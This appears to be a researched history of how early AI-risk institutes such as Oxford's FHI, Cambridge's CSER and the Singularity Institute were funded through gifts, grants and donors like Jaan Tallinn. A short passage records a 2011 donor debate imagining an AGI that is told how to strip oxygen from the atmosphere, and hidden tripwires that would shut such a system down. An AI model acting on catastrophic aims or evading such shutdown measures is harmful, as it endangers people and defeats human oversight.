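# How the first AI futures institutes were funded: technology donors and British charitable trusts, 2005 to 2026

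## The institutes, their donors and how universities take outside money

An AI futures institute is a research centre that studies the long-run effects of artificial intelligence on humanity, either on its own or alongside other large risks. The first ones opened between 2005 and 2016, and a few technology entrepreneurs and charitable trusts paid to start them. A charitable trust is a body whose trustees must spend its money on stated charitable purposes. Much of the institutes' research concerned existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects.

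The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the oldest institute, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at Oxford in 2005. The university initially set it up for three years, according to the institute's *FHI Final Report*, but it lasted almost twenty. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) followed at Cambridge in November 2012. According to the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. CSER studies engineered diseases and extreme climate change as well as AI.

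The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a charity that began in Boston and belongs to no university. FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) gives its aim as to "steer transformative technology toward benefiting life and away from extreme risks". FLI received money from donors and passed large sums on to researchers elsewhere. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is the only one of the four to work on AI alone. Cambridge leads it, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and elsewhere. The circle of people involved was small. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, ran research programmes at FHI from 2011, then built up CSER and helped to develop CFI, according to CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge.

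| Donor | Source of the money | Institute | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin | Technology entrepreneur | FHI, as a small part of a gift to Oxford | 2005 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype | CSER | By 2014 |
| Elon Musk | Head of Tesla and SpaceX | FLI, for grants to researchers | 2015 |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | Charitable foundation | CSER | 2015 |
| Leverhulme Trust | Charitable trust | CFI | 2015, for ten years |

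### Why the work leaned on private money

When the University of Cambridge announced CSER in 2012, Price admitted that the subject could sound like science fiction, but saw this as a reason to set up the centre. Price argued that if the risks were real, leaving them "outside the scope of 'serious' investigation" for reasons that were really sociological made things worse. Price thought a centre at Cambridge could give them "academic respectability".

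Academic respectability also affected funding. Public research councils rely on reviewers from established disciplines, but the question of whether machine intelligence might end human civilisation spans philosophy, computer science and several other fields, and people who worked on it had no departments or journals of their own. Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, reported that a large CSER proposal to the European Research Council, the EU's funder of basic research, had narrowly failed. The proposal, for around £5 million, would have paid for a director and eight or nine junior researchers. CSER attributed the failure to having asked for a lot of money for something that was not a traditional discipline.

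Adrian Currie, a philosopher at CSER, later generalised the complaint, arguing that existential risk research should reward a particular kind of creativity and that the incentives in most traditional sciences are badly suited to this. A CSER researcher would be inclined to think so, however, and the European reviewers had ranked the proposal highly. Expensive bids from centres that have yet to start any research ordinarily fail, and that seems a better explanation for the rejection than contempt for the subject.

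FHI's accounts also show that private donors were not the only ones willing to pay. By April 2014 it had a budget of about £700,000 a year, and more than 80% of that came from industry and academic funders through two large projects. (Beckstead worked at FHI and warned readers of a possible bias, but these are plain budget figures.) FHI struggled to get such funders to pay for things that did not look like a research project, such as thesis prizes for promising students, a summer school, or a researcher's salary in the months between two grants. Private money mattered most at the start and for costs that these funders did not cover. FHI had about £100,000 in reserves and unrestricted funds, and had recently drawn down its reserves to keep two people on.

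Some charitable trusts wanted unusual proposals. The Leverhulme Trust's *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2021* welcomes applicants who "take appropriate risks" and cross disciplinary boundaries. The trust works in responsive mode, meaning applicants choose the topic. The University of Manchester's *The Leverhulme Trust* warns staff that established groups are a poor fit if they work on themes in which the research councils have a significant interest. Working on a topic the councils neglected was therefore no handicap with this funder, and may have helped.

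According to guidance from the University of Worcester (2025), the trust does not fund research with an explicit element of advocacy, or research meant mainly to gather evidence for immediate policy initiatives. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted CSER to be "powerful" in politics as well as in academia. If the trust had the same rules a decade earlier, CSER needed another funder for the political part of that plan.

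### Gifts, project grants and centre grants

A gift is money that a donor gives to a university, which promises few or no research outputs in return. Under the University of Cambridge's *Procedures for Handling Donations* (2025), money counts as a donation only if the funder gets no ownership of a product, no financial benefit and no control in return. Cambridge therefore does not count money as a donation if the funder wants exclusive access to the results, a share of any patents or a say in who is hired. The donor may still name a purpose, and once the donor puts it in writing, the University of Oxford treats the gift as restricted and may not spend it on anything else.

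Seed funding, a first and often small sum that lets a body exist and apply for larger money, usually comes from gifts. Tallinn's money was CSER's seed funding. It paid for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, some travel, a website and workshops, and so covered the people and meetings that go into writing a grant application. Bostrom remembered Martin's money in similar terms. *The misfit prodigy* quotes him as saying that FHI had been "a little space" in which to work full-time on "big-picture questions".

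A project grant pays for a specified piece of research, with a budget, an end date and reports. In 2021 the Leverhulme Trust offered project grants of up to £500,000 over five years. Applicants choose their own question, but they have to choose it before they start. The trust then compares their work with the ambitions in the original bid and grades every report.

At FHI the difference affected how researchers spent their time. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Daniel Dewey and Bostrom could work almost entirely on what they thought most important, while the other researchers faced "fairly substantial constraints from institutional funders". A single philanthropist, Alexander Tamas, funded Dewey's post, but Bostrom's salary came from one of the large projects, so a well-drafted project and a senior position could evidently give a researcher about as much freedom as a gift.

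Cambridge can also record a gift of more than £50,000 for a specific piece of research as a grant, with lighter budget controls than usual, according to its *Donations for Research*. This benefits the university because the money then counts as research income in the national assessment of research quality.

A centre grant is a long award that pays for a whole research centre, and it is the closest an outside funder can come to providing a department. In 2021 the Leverhulme Trust offered up to £10 million over ten years, to a named director, for work that would "establish or reshape a significant field of study". Ten years gives the director time to hire people, drop a line of work that fails and start another, without returning to the funder each time.

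The host university pays for part of a Leverhulme centre. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026) sets out how much a bidder should expect to contribute in kind, meaning in staff time, space or studentships rather than cash. Going by earlier rounds, the trust will pay for someone to cover up to a third of a centre leader's teaching, for three years only. Other senior academics give their time free. Glasgow suggests one university-funded research student for every £1 million of grant, or ten for a full award.

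Matched funding is money given on condition that the recipient raises more elsewhere. In 2014 CSER had interest from a foundation that typically paid for half of a project, so a small gift could secure a grant of the same size. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to cover the other half of the first year with seed funding and donations. CSER also had a promise of £50,000 a year, but needed another £20,000 a year to pay for a junior researcher.

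### Who pays for a £100,000 post

In this invented example, a university hires a junior researcher for one year at a full cost of £100,000. Salary, pension and national insurance cost £50,000, and travel and other direct expenses cost £6,000. The other £44,000 is overheads, the building and administrative costs that research causes but many charities do not pay. The Healthcare Infection Society's *Costings summary*, written for applicants to that charity, lists overheads as premises, staff shared between projects, and services such as personnel, finance and the library.

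A charity that pays only direct costs would give £56,000, which is close to the real average. In 2024-25, UK charities covered 55.8% of the full cost of the research they sponsored in England and Northern Ireland, according to the Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026), the regulator's yearly analysis of university costs.

The government makes up some of the difference through the Charity Research Support Fund, which dates from 2006. Richards (2025), in *The Charity Research Support Fund*, put its value at 18p for every £1 of charity income, down from 33p in 2008. At 18p, the university receives £10,080 for the post and must cover the remaining £33,920. At the 2008 rate, it would have had to cover £25,520. Richards lobbies for the Institute of Cancer Research, which wants the fund reformed, but the rate fell simply because charities more than doubled their spending while ministers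 added £21 million to the fund. Research England (2026), which distributes the money in England, has set the 2026-27 budget at £223 million, a rise of £4 million.

According to the *QR Charity Support Fund technical guide* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, each university's share of the fund depends on its average charity income over four years, and only income won in open competition counts. This includes Leverhulme grants but excludes gifts from software millionaires. If the donor pays UK tax, however, the university can use the Gift Aid scheme to reclaim 25p from the tax authorities for every £1 given.

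| Who funds the post | Funder pays | Top-up from government | University finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, after open competition | £56,000 | £10,080 | £33,920 |
| Individual who pays UK tax | £56,000 | £14,000 | £30,000 |
| Individual who does not | £56,000 | nothing | £44,000 |
| Research council | £69,800 | nothing | £30,200 |

The last row uses the councils' average recovery rate for 2024-25. UKRI usually agrees to pay 80% of the full cost, but universities recovered only 69.8% across the sector. Universities in England also receive a general research grant that they can spread over all these cases, so the final column overstates the shortfall a little. Outside research funding still loses money for the host university. The Office for Students put the sector's research deficit at almost £5.5 billion for the year, and universities cover part of this with fees from overseas students.

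Actual prices at FHI were lower than in the example. In 2014, a researcher cost £55,000 a year with only the essentials, or about £77,000 with travel, conferences and a share of administrators' and supervisors' time. Oxford charged £8,000 of that for infrastructure, plus office rent. It required full costing for research council grants, but FHI could usually get this waived for philanthropic ones. A donation therefore paid for more research at FHI than a research council grant of the same size, and Oxford covered the remaining overheads.

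### Written conditions and unwritten expectations

For a gift of £100,000 or less, Cambridge normally needs only an exchange of letters stating the amount, the payment dates, the use of the money and any reports due. More complicated gifts need a formal agreement, and gifts over £100,000 go to the Vice-Chancellor for acceptance. A department that receives a major gift also agrees to spend it on the donor's terms. Grants add an end date, a budget and sometimes a matching requirement. An outsider could check these conditions against the documents, but the documents can be hard to get. FHI wrote progress reports for its institutional funders, who asked it not to keep them online.

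Expectations are harder to establish, because a donor may hope for prestige, certain kinds of results or access to interesting people without saying so in a letter. Some are written down. The Leverhulme Trust requires researchers to acknowledge its support in their publications, and Cambridge lets donors put their name on a post if they pay its full price. Cambridge also warns departments that money may no longer count as a donation if they offer the funder access to academics in return.

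Both universities have rules against gifts that come with an expectation of influence. The University of Oxford's *Donations and research funding* states that the university accepts money only if it will not influence its decisions. The *Oxford Donor Charter* promises donors progress reports and news of appointments, but reserves the choice of candidates to Oxford. Cambridge's current procedures date from 2025, long after most of the gifts in this history, but its ethical guidelines go back to 2001 and already included the question of whether the terms of a gift would "limit freedom of inquiry".

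Rules like these apply when a university accepts a gift, and they do much less to limit the influence of gifts it still hopes to receive. Cambridge tells departments to stay in touch with donors through events, open days and newsletters, because this is "key" to further gifts. In April 2014, FHI had no guaranteed grant income beyond April 2016, and the project that paid Bostrom's salary was due to end eight months before that. Its staff had good reason to think about what a future funder might like, even if no agreement they had signed restricted their work.

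## Technology fortunes and the first institutes, 2000 to 2011

James Martin studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and, according to The Independent, made his fortune from books on information technology. He was also known for bringing computer science into government and business. In June 2005 he gave Oxford £60 million ($100 million) for an interdisciplinary research school. Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005) reported that Martin thought university researchers had become too specialised, and gave global warming and shorter working hours as examples of what they might study together. A press officer called it "a virtual school in a way" because it had no real central base.

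Oxford named the school the James Martin 21st Century School, and later the Oxford Martin School. The gift was an endowment, capital that a university invests so that it can spend the returns. FHI opened inside the School in 2005 and received only a small share of the money. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, put the School's payments at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. The School paid this as a multi-year grant with several extensions, and in the early years FHI could afford only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom.

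The School asked FHI to look out for long-term, overarching problems while its other institutes worked on more specific ones. The School's director, Ian Goldin, also wanted research that could change policy, and expected researchers to be able to answer "so what?". Sandberg mentions no target for outside income, but £200,000 a year was not enough, and FHI had to look for more.

### Martin's matching offer

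In March 2009, during the financial crisis, Martin offered the School another $50 million if other donors would match it within a year, and they did. Newman (2010), in *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it*, reported that Oxford had found 30 donors, including the financiers George Soros and Adrian Beecroft, who gave at least $1 million each.

According to the James Martin 21st Century School's *Special edition summer newsletter 2010*, more than 35 groups applied for matched funding and the School chose 19 projects. Fifteen were new institutes or programmes, on subjects from solar cells to vaccine design, and the other four went to existing institutes other than FHI.

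The $1 million entry price may explain this. That was about £650,000 at the exchange rate of the time, and FHI's donations from private individuals totalled only £760,000 before 2016. Donors who cared about tropical diseases or climate change were much easier to find in 2009 than donors who would spend that much on the risk of human extinction.

FHI did better when the School dealt with it directly. In 2011 it won a second large award, worth £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014, for a programme on the impacts of future technology. A private donor added £225,000, far less than the one-for-one match that Martin had demanded in 2009.

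### Who else paid for FHI

FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics of human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. FHI shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, and the two worked together on the Oxford part of the study, which was about improving people's mental abilities. FHI's researchers wrote the papers the EU had paid for and tried to save some time for the questions they cared about more.

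FHI's researchers published a great deal, including 40 journal papers by July 2007, but Sandberg concedes that they wrote a fair amount of it to satisfy grants. He quotes FHI's complaint that, without enough private money, "we have to chase academic funding pots", and that private donors might then see the less relevant work and decide not to give. A small institute could only get out of this situation with unrestricted money.

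No company appears among FHI's main funders before 2012. Peter Taylor, an FHI associate, had started a network to bring scientific knowledge of risk to insurers, but FHI's first corporate sponsor was the reinsurer Amlin, which paid £900,000 between 2013 and 2016. Sandberg divides FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 into 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. These shares add up to 100% without the EU money, so they cannot be complete, but they show how heavily FHI relied on Martin's endowment.

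Martin had not funded FHI as an AI institute, and it was not yet one. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). A project grant for the original book might well have required him to finish the other chapters. FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011 and hired Stuart Armstrong that year to work on the technical side of AI safety. By then its enhancement research was winding down.

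### The Singularity Institute

In the United States, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute stated in its tax filings that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "friendly" meant that the machine would not wipe people out in pursuit of its goals. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

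The Institute was not part of a university and relied mainly on donations. It began near Atlanta. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a study of its tax filings by a reader of Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, reports that it had about $32,000 at the end of 2004. In February 2005 it moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, which had more potential donors. That December Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match up to $100,000 of other people's donations. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the challenge reached its target and that Thiel joined the Institute's board of advisers before the challenge closed.

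| When | Amount | From | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 to February 2006 | $100,000 | Peter Thiel, matching other gifts | Timelines Wiki |
| 2007 | $125,000 | Peter Thiel | *SIAI—An Examination* |
| 2007 | $123,000 | Robert Zahra | *SIAI—An Examination* |
| 2007 | $75,000 | Brian Cartmell | *SIAI—An Examination* |
| 2009 | $631,794 | All sources | Karnofsky |
| December 2010 to January 2011 | Up to $125,000 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans, matching other gifts | Timelines Wiki |
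| Year to February 2011 | $500,000 to $700,000 | All sources, including $250,000 from Thiel | Karnofsky |

The rough figures in the last row come from notes that Karnofsky (2011) took while interviewing the Institute's staff. According to the notes, the Institute's costs were about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned $80,000, the president, Michael Vassar, earned $60,000, and two other full-time employees earned less. Some visiting fellows worked for room and board. The Institute also ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which had begun to make a small profit.

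Thiel therefore supplied between a third and a half of the Institute's income that year, and its reserves would not have lasted twelve months without donations. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that a contractor had stolen $118,803, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts. The Institute made her its chief compliance officer.

### How Tallinn came to AI risk

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, sold his shares in Skype after eBay bought the company in 2005 and was looking for something to do. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* describes how in 2007 he came across "Staring into the Singularity", an essay in which Yudkowsky predicted that machines would overtake human intelligence and end human civilisation within thirty years. Tallinn wrote a program to collect more than 1,000 of Yudkowsky's other writings and spent most of a year reading them.

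Tallinn then emailed Yudkowsky, and they talked for four hours in a café in Millbrae, California. Going by the magazine's account, this was in about 2009. Afterwards Tallinn wrote the Institute a cheque for $5,000.

Tallinn's next gift with a known date was the matching offer he and Evans made in December 2010. By 2018 he had given the Institute over $600,000 more and FHI over $310,000, but Popular Science does not report how much of either sum came before 2012. He started small. The Institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas without finding one.

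### Tallinn's conversations with GiveWell

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which assesses charities for donors. He agreed that AI could be an existential risk but doubted that the Institute had the right people. He saw few publications and no patents or products, and he thought a team with rare insight should have produced some. He had not known that Tallinn was a supporter, and said that talking to Tallinn might change his mind.

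Karnofsky and Tallinn held a call on 10 May 2011 with Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and then argued by email until 24 June. Their published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is an unusually full record of a donor's reasons for giving.

The Institute's results had little to do with Tallinn's support. He said that he had limited knowledge of its research and that its main contribution was pointing out the problem. He wanted it to build tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it behaved unexpectedly. An AGI is a machine that can do any intellectual task as well as people can.

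Karnofsky objected that this was like designing Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn answered that he put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster at a double-digit percentage, and that someone with a terminal disease looks for a cure even if the timing is not ideal. Amodei doubted that anyone understood the danger well enough for this to work, and suggested that trying to prevent a disaster might cause it, just as trying to defuse a bomb might set it off.

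Most of the emails concerned the narrower question of whether the first AGI would have goals of its own. Karnofsky expected it to work like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. It would take in data, predict the results of an action and display the answer. Because it would have no goals of its own, he thought the Institute's theories about how to give a machine safe goals would be irrelevant.

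Tallinn replied that somebody could easily connect this program to a second one that carried out its advice. He imagined the second program repeatedly querying the first about which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Developers would also be tempted to have a powerful predictor write its own successor.

In Tallinn's summary, Karnofsky could be right only if the first AGI was of the Google Maps kind, its predictions had no side effects, and nobody could use it to build a more dangerous machine. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky did not fully accept the summary but said it was close enough. He thought almost all existing software already worked like Google Maps, and that people would not let an AGI act by itself until they were very confident it was safe. He also thought more limited AI would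 most likely make the Institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI.

Given Tallinn's probabilities, it was reasonable to fund a group that had produced very little. But those probabilities do not show that this particular group was any good, and his case for it was weak. He vouched for the staff's intelligence as a programmer who had talked to them. Less than four months after helping to raise more money for the group, he told Karnofsky that it seemed to have enough for what it was doing.

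Karnofsky (2012) set out fair doubts about the Institute at length, and its new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, agreed with the complaints about its past competence. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Karnofsky went on to co-found, later gave MIRI $500,000 "despite our strong reservations about MIRI’s research".

### What a university host was worth

FHI and the Singularity Institute were about the same size. The Singularity Institute had no university behind it but was not obviously poorer. Its receipts in 2009 were about twice what the Martin School paid FHI in an average year. Both institutes relied on one rich man. Thiel could stop giving to the Singularity Institute, but Martin had already handed over his endowment, and the School stood between him and FHI's researchers.

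Oxford gave FHI academic standing. FHI could take part in an EU project, publish through the university's press and invite established academics to its conferences. Two of the Singularity Institute's staff were trying to get its ideas into academic journals, largely for the prestige, but Karnofsky still criticized it for its lack of achievements.

In return, Oxford had a say in whom FHI hired and, less directly, in what they wrote. Academics from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, and new researchers had to produce work that other academics would recognise. It seems very unlikely that such a panel would have appointed Yudkowsky, who had no degree. FHI still got some benefit from his work by inviting him to write for its book *Global Catastrophic Risks* and to speak at its 2008 conference.

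The Singularity Institute could hire whom it liked and change its plans at once. It spent two years on a new programming language, Flare, and then dropped it. In 2011 Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to sort out the research on nutrition, partly to prove that the Institute's people were good at thinking. A university committee would probably have stopped the panel, and rightly, but it might also have stopped Yudkowsky from spending years on the online essays that drew Tallinn to the Institute.

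Independence also proved more durable. In 2024, the year Oxford closed FHI, MIRI spent $6.51 million and had assets of $16.5 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Nobody could have known this in 2011, when the subject lacked academic respectability above all. Tallinn told Karnofsky that he knew of two to five groups working on AI safety and that the world needed many more. The next group he funded was at Cambridge.

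## Jaan Tallinn's gift and the founding of CSER, 2011 to 2014

In the summer of 2011 Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen. Price was about to move to Cambridge as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. Tallinn was one of the founders of Skype, "so I thought I'd better talk to him", Price says in Hebden's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015). When Price asked what he did these days, Tallinn replied that he spent a lot of his time trying to get people to take the risk from AI seriously, and that he thought an AI accident was as likely to kill him as heart disease or cancer.

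Price told the story eighteen months later in the New York Times, in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price, 2013). He already knew the argument that machines might one day improve themselves so fast that they would leave people far behind. He wrote that he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, and that he had not expected to hear it from a software engineer with his feet "so firmly on the ground".

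Tallinn had been looking for this effect. In *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat (2018)*, he said that his programming career had given him a "brand" he could lend to arguments that he thought were true but that people would otherwise dismiss. He gave the example of Price, who, by Tallinn's account, had heard the arguments many times and began to take them seriously only because a practical software person did.

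Price wrote that he had not yet seen a strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn was in the taxi. He argued that people dominate their environment because of their intelligence, which has hardly changed for many thousands of years. It also developed under tight limits, such as the width of the birth canal and a supply of about 1,000 calories a day. Machines would have different limits and might do the same things much faster and better. Price saw no compelling reason to be confident that people would fare reasonably well through that change.

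He asked readers who doubted that machines could get so far whether a machine could do what a fish or an early mammal can do. Wherever they drew the line, he asked what biology did next that no machine could do.

Tallinn's success with Skype was a fair reason to look again at whether AI will kill anyone, though it was poor evidence about the answer. Price claimed no great expertise in AI, and he was proposing only that a university should study the question.

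### Martin Rees and the launch

Price already knew Martin Rees, who was then Master of Trinity College and had been President of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. Rees had published a book on the subject, *Our Final Century*, in 2003. He worried most about biotechnology, and had offered bets that a biological disaster would kill about a million people within a few years. Price thought he could act as "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their contacts.

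Price met Tallinn privately soon after Copenhagen. According to Hebden, Price then spoke to Rees, and they arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge so that all three could meet. They agreed at that meeting to set up a centre. Price also took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, where colleagues queued to thank Tallinn for keeping them in touch with distant grandchildren.

None of these accounts dates the lecture, and CSER's founding date depends on which event is counted. In *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*, betterthanwell (2012), a user of the website LessWrong who had only just heard of CSER, dated its first announcement to April 2012. Price counts from June 2012, when the founders put up a website under the name Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. CSER held its tenth-anniversary panel in 2021, which implies counting from the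 taxi ride in 2011. For the three years after the website went up, the founders were mostly trying to raise money for a centre.

The three founders announced their plan in November 2012. The University of Cambridge's announcement said only that a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer had come together "to propose a new centre", but many newspapers reported that Cambridge was opening one. Within about two days, Google News listed 119 sources covering the story. One LessWrong reader went through 16 of the articles and found that eight used a picture from the *Terminator* films and eleven mentioned the films.

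Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former genomics researcher and then a project manager at FHI, joined that discussion. He had no official role at CSER but was in touch with its founders. He said they had run a deliberate "media splash" campaign, which was now over. Someone had pointed out that CSER did not seem to have published anything. Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that it did not yet exist "in a practical sense", because it employed nobody and the founders were still gathering seed funding.

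### How much Tallinn gave

Two sources give different figures for Tallinn's first gift. Popular Science reported in 2018 that he had co-founded CSER in 2012 "with an initial outlay of close to $200,000". In notes of an April 2014 conversation with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Beckstead put Tallinn's seed funding at £60,000, then about $100,000.

The lower figure is more reliable for the first gift because it came from the man who was spending the money, while some of it was still in the account. The magazine's higher figure may include later payments. By April 2014 CSER also had a promise of £50,000 a year from a donor unnamed in the notes. If that donor was Tallinn, one year's payment would bring his total to £110,000, or roughly $183,000. This is a guess, however, and Tallinn is named in the notes as the donor of the £60,000 but not of the annual sum.

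No source says how long the gift was meant to last. Popular Science dates it to 2012, though the founders were still looking for seed money at the end of that November. It had arrived by August 2013, when Ó hÉigeartaigh posted *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, and CSER still had some of it left eight months later. The same amount would have paid for one researcher at FHI for about a year, without travel or conferences.

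Tallinn's gift could last because CSER paid for only part of one person's time. Ó hÉigeartaigh became CSER's acting manager in August 2013 but kept his job at FHI. CSER used the gift to pay FHI for a fraction of his hours, and FHI used that payment to hire part-time staff, some of whom were also to work on CSER's business. The gift also covered a little administrative support at Cambridge, as well as travel, the website and events. Rees was organising two workshops at which senior scientists and policymakers would discuss the risks from emerging technologies.

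The biggest task was raising more money. Ó hÉigeartaigh's list of what the gift would pay for in 2013 included lectures, workshops, public outreach and "staff time on grant-writing and fundraising", but no research posts.

Tallinn could presumably have afforded to give more. A reader of the LessWrong version of the post, *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, asked why the organisers were not paying for the project themselves. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that Price and Rees were not wealthy enough to do so, and that Tallinn was also funding FHI, MIRI and other groups. He added that a centre with money from respected academic funders "looks more reputable than one that is mainly funded by its own organisers".

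This was probably right, though it was also convenient for a fundraiser to believe. CSER's founders wanted other academics to take the subject seriously, and a centre funded entirely by Tallinn would have looked like his hobby. Tallinn also normally started small. In the 2018 interview he said he gives new groups some seed money, then more if they "stay around" and become productive. He had backed between ten and twenty organisations and projects this way.

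### What Tallinn wanted from Cambridge

Tallinn's fullest explanations of his aims for CSER date from 2018 or later, so he may have tidied them in hindsight. At the anniversary panel, according to CSER (2021), he said that the study of existential risk had lacked three things in 2011: funding, talented people and reputation. He said academics needed all three before they would risk their careers on the subject. Sixty thousand pounds was too little to do much about funding or talent, but a centre at Cambridge could improve the field's reputation. In 2021 Tallinn thought it had, partly because its name combined "Cambridge University" with "existential risk".

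He also told the panel that the founders had started with three different visions: a centre with strong links to the British government, a centre that would give the topic more impact in the world, and a place for "hardcore" academic research. CSER's account of the panel does not identify which founder held which vision. Rees had long pressed Cambridge to take part in large policy questions, so the centre with government links was most likely his idea.

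Tallinn cared mostly about AI, but CSER was never limited to it. Hebden reports that under Rees's influence it soon took on synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale interference with the climate). This breadth had a practical advantage, because a centre for AI risk alone would have had little to offer people like the Cambridge zoologist who told Price that he worried most about designer bacteria and that the risk from AI seemed comparatively far-fetched.

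Tallinn seems to have seen it much the same way. He told Popular Science that the other risks were "really just gateway drugs", and that people would come to CSER worried about climate change and then learn to worry about AI. At a college dinner during the same visit he told another guest that he was "not interested in near-term risks".

Five years later Tallinn was more generous, calling CSER a "broad-spectrum antibiotic" because it covered so many dangers, as Chace reports in *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*. The earlier remark better explains why a donor with Tallinn's views would fund the work of CSER's biologists, though it does not show that he asked for anything in return.

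No gift agreement or written condition on Tallinn's gift is public. The University of Cambridge's fundraising page, *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, mentions his "generous donation" but gives no sum, term or purpose narrower than setting up the centre. The page also includes the line "Our senior academics set the agenda", but this is a general statement about giving to Cambridge. Under the university's current rules, a gift of this size would need only an exchange of letters, and nobody has published any.

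A co-founder has less need of written conditions than an outside donor does. Tallinn helped to decide what CSER was for before there was anything to attach conditions to, and CSER's *Jaan Tallinn*, a profile page, lists him as a member of its advisory board. He had no executive post. Price took the lead, while Tallinn made introductions, spoke to the press and for a time helped with the design of the website. Ó hÉigeartaigh set about relieving him of the website, since he thought a man with Tallinn's earning power and influence had better things to do. (Tallinn was also an investor in AI companies, among them DeepMind.)

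### Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz

The next two donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, gave to the same kind of work. CSER announced in an undated notice that they had agreed to "build on" Tallinn's seed funding. The notice also reports that CSER's first big grant application had failed, so it must date from the end of 2013 or early 2014.

Wage worked in finance. He had studied practical ethics at Princeton with the philosopher Peter Singer, and had calculated as a student that he could save about a hundred lives by giving away a tenth of an average income. He belonged to 80,000 Hours, an organisation in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find out where money and careers do the most good. He came to CSER from this movement, to which Karnofsky, who had doubts about the Singularity Institute, also belonged.

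Elenowitz had a more conventional background for a university donor. She was managing director of Golden Seeds, a New York fund that invests in young companies, and chaired the advisory council of Yale's institute for entrepreneurs. She had also worked with Cambridge's fundraising office.

Wage and Elenowitz's money was to last a year. CSER said in its notice that the money would support workshops and lectures, grant writing and fundraising, a network of researchers, and work with the media, but did not give the sums. Beckstead records that an extra £24,000 had recently "supplemented" Tallinn's gift. He does not name the donor, but the timing and wording both fit Wage and Elenowitz. The £24,000 allowed Ó hÉigeartaigh to increase his time on CSER from 30% to 80% and move to Cambridge to work there four days a week.

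The promise of £50,000 a year fits Wage and Elenowitz less well, because CSER expected it to continue for three years and meant it for a junior researcher, and there is no such post in the notice about them. By April 2014, three known donors and perhaps one unknown donor had given or promised money, but CSER still needed another £20,000 a year to afford one researcher.

### The first grant applications

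CSER's founders applied for a large grant almost at once. After the announcement in November 2012, Price approached FHI about raising money together, and in January 2013 they submitted a proposal titled "A New Science of Existential Risk" to the European Research Council. They asked for about £5 million over five years, more than eighty times Tallinn's gift.

The proposal's four lead investigators were Price, Rees, Nick Bostrom and Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who had worked on sustainability and on what one generation owes to the next. Dasgupta was a shrewd choice because reviewers would see an eminent scholar from an established field in which the long-run future was already a normal subject.

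FHI played a large part in this. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that "we" had submitted the application, and FHI considered establishing CSER one of its highest priorities. In August 2013 he was still describing the purchase of his time as about to begin, so FHI seems to have paid for his work on the first bid, at a time when it was short of unrestricted money. It had a direct interest in the outcome, since the grant would have supported joint work by researchers at both institutes.

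Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI in California, also gave CSER advice and offered to send some of MIRI's volunteers to do tasks for it. In 2013 these groups acted more like branches of one project than competitors for the same donors. When a LessWrong reader looked forward to healthy rivalry between Oxford and Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh joked that he no longer knew whom to support at water polo and tiddlywinks.

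The proposal passed the first two rounds of assessment. Ó hÉigeartaigh told readers in August that if it also passed the third, CSER could expect to be hiring a full research team the following spring. The proposal failed in the final round. An application that autumn to the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public funder, also failed, although according to Ó hÉigeartaigh the reviewers ranked it highly.

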